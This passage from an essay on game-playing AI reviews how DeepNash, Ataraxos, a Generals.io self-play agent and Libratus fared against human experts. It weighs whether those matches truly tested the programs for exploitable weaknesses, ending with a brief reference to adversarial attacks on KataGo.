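DeepNash played on Gravon, an online Stratego site, in April 2022 and won 42 of 50 games. DeepMind (2022) said that DeepNash's play converges to a Nash equilibrium, which makes it very hard to exploit, and offered its all-time top-three ranking on the site as a sign of this. But a high ranking doesn't show that a strategy is hard to exploit. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who always plays rock can rank high if most opponents play scissors, even though anyone can beat that player with paper.

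Sokota and colleagues give further reasons for caution. Most strong players had left Gravon by then, and only 25 people appear in its final ranking for 2022. The opponents didn't know they were playing a program, so they had no reason to look for the weaknesses that programs have. They also didn't know that its strategy was fixed and that a trick that worked once would work again. At the 2023 Stratego World Championship, DeepNash won 19 demonstration games and lost 9, including games against most of the highest-ranked players it faced. This result doesn't depend on the judgement of Sokota and colleagues, who built a rival program.

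Their program, Ataraxos, learned by regularised self-play, starting from random play. Training began with large updates and a strong pull towards random moves, and both shrank as it went on. As in the xy game, the pull has to be strong enough for the size of the updates. The program stayed underdeveloped if the pull weakened too slowly. If it weakened too quickly, the program improved rapidly at first, but its choices then became too predictable, which often made it easy to exploit.

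One network learned to arrange the 40 pieces and another learned to move them, both trained on the results of the same games. This took about 160 million games and a week on 16 graphics processors. A third network, which guesses the opponent's hidden pieces, took four days on four processors. Sokota and colleagues put the total cost at less than $8,000, compared with roughly $3 million to $4.5 million for DeepNash. The DeepNash estimate relies partly on one of its developers' memory of how long training took.

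Ataraxos won 15 games, lost 1 and drew 4 against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion whom Sokota and colleagues call the most decorated Stratego player of all time. They told him that the program would not adapt to his play, spread the 20 games over three weeks so that he could prepare, and paid him $1,000 plus $100 for each win and $50 for each draw.

If the games had been independent, a program no better than Niemeijer would have won at least 15 of the 16 decisive games about once in 3,900 attempts. They were not independent, because he could change his approach as he learned. This makes the calculation less exact but the result more relevant to exploitability. He won only one of the 20 games, so he did not find a reliable way to beat the program over the match.

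Ataraxos won 38 of 40 games against visitors to the 2025 world championship. These games tested it against more styles of play, but each player had little chance to learn from earlier games.

Barrage Stratego gives each player 8 pieces, and single games depend more on chance than in standard Stratego. Sokota and colleagues ran four series of 50 games against three of the four top-ranked players, who knew that the program would not adapt. The first three series used the network without search because another part of training had not finished.

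| Opponent | World ranking | Program | Wins | Losses | Draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Axel Hangg | 4 | Network only | 29 | 17 | 4 |
| Sébastien Crot | 3 | Network only | 36 | 12 | 2 |
| Pim Niemeijer | 1 | Network only | 26 | 21 | 3 |
| Pim Niemeijer | 1 | Network with search | 31 | 14 | 5 |

Niemeijer's first series was close. An evenly matched program would win at least 26 of 47 decisive games about 28 percent of the time. He began the second series knowing how the program tended to arrange its pieces, because both versions used the same network to arrange them, yet he did worse. What he had learned helped him less than search helped the program. The two series don't show whether he would have done better against an unchanged program.

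### Two months on the Generals.io ladder

The Generals.io agent is a more direct test of plain self-play because it trained only against its current network. Training took seven days on four graphics processors. From 8 April to 8 June 2026, the same network played rated games on the public ladder under two account names, and the site's software chose its opponents. It won 946 of 1,147 games (82.5 percent) and ranked first in all ten weekly standings that overlapped this period.

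The agent's win rate fell from 88 percent against people rated below 80 to 70 percent against those rated 100 or more. Straka and colleagues estimate from this trend that a player would need a rating of about 132 to win half their games against it, but the highest-rated person it faced had a rating of 109.

*Superhuman Generals.io agent from self-play reinforcement learning* (Straka, 2026) reports that its agent won 189 games and lost 67 against Mithraaaa, whom the community regards as the best player ever. It won 32 and lost 18 against the other top-rated player, shimatetsu. These totals include 15 games played after the two months. Both players knew they were facing a bot.

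**Whether opponents improved.** Repeated games against a fixed network gave these players a chance to find a weakness, so a falling win rate over time would suggest that they had. Straka and colleagues don't report a win rate by week, although they have released the game records needed to calculate one. The available figures show no sign of a decline:

- During the two months, the agent won 209 of 291 games against the two top players, or 72 percent. In the 15 later games it won 12, or 80 percent. With so few games, its true win rate in the later period could plausibly be anywhere from about 52 to 96 percent.
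- Its lead over the next-best account in the weekly standings was between 2.7 and 10.0 rating points in the first four weeks and between 16.8 and 20.4 in the last three. The agent did not change, so it can't have improved. But the site's ratings also depend on how often people play, and the next-best account varied from week to week, so the growing lead doesn't show that its opponents got worse.

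A good ladder position can hide a weakness, as it did for an earlier agent that Straka trained to imitate people and then improved by self-play. It reached the top 100 with an extremely aggressive style, but players who knew how to defend and build a lasting advantage could beat it. The 2026 agent did well against every group of opponents, so it probably has no flaw this obvious. By the time Straka wrote his account, it had slipped to second on the ladder, as other developers built on its published code.

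### Which matches tested for weaknesses

The table compares the conditions under which people could look for weaknesses. The third column gives the most games that one person played, or the average where individual figures aren't available.

| Program | Did its strategy stay fixed? | Games per person | What opponents knew and stood to gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Libratus | No, patched overnight | 30,000 hands on average | Saw all its hands each day; shared $200,000 by results |
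| DeepNash on Gravon | Yes | 50 games in total, against various people | Did not know it was a program |
| Ataraxos, Stratego | Yes | 20 | Knew it would not adapt; paid for wins and draws |
| Ataraxos, Barrage | Yes, except that search was added for the last series | 100 | Knew it would not adapt |
| Generals.io agent | Yes | 256 | Knew it was a bot; played for their ladder rating |

Niemeijer's Stratego match comes closest to testing whether a person can exploit the program. He knew its strategy was fixed, had time to prepare, and earned more by winning. The match's main limit is its length, since a weakness that takes 50 games to notice would probably not appear in 20. On the Generals.io ladder, one very strong player played more than ten times as many games, but with weaker incentives and no organised attempt to find a flaw. The Libratus match gave its players the most information and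 the most money, but the program was repaired overnight, so the match is weak evidence about any fixed strategy.

Even the best of these matches was a much smaller search for weaknesses than the attacks on KataGo. Kellin Pelrine's wins against KataGo suggest that people can exploit a weakness they would be unlikely to find themselves, so a match against an expert who has studied a trained adversary's games would be a harder test than any of these.
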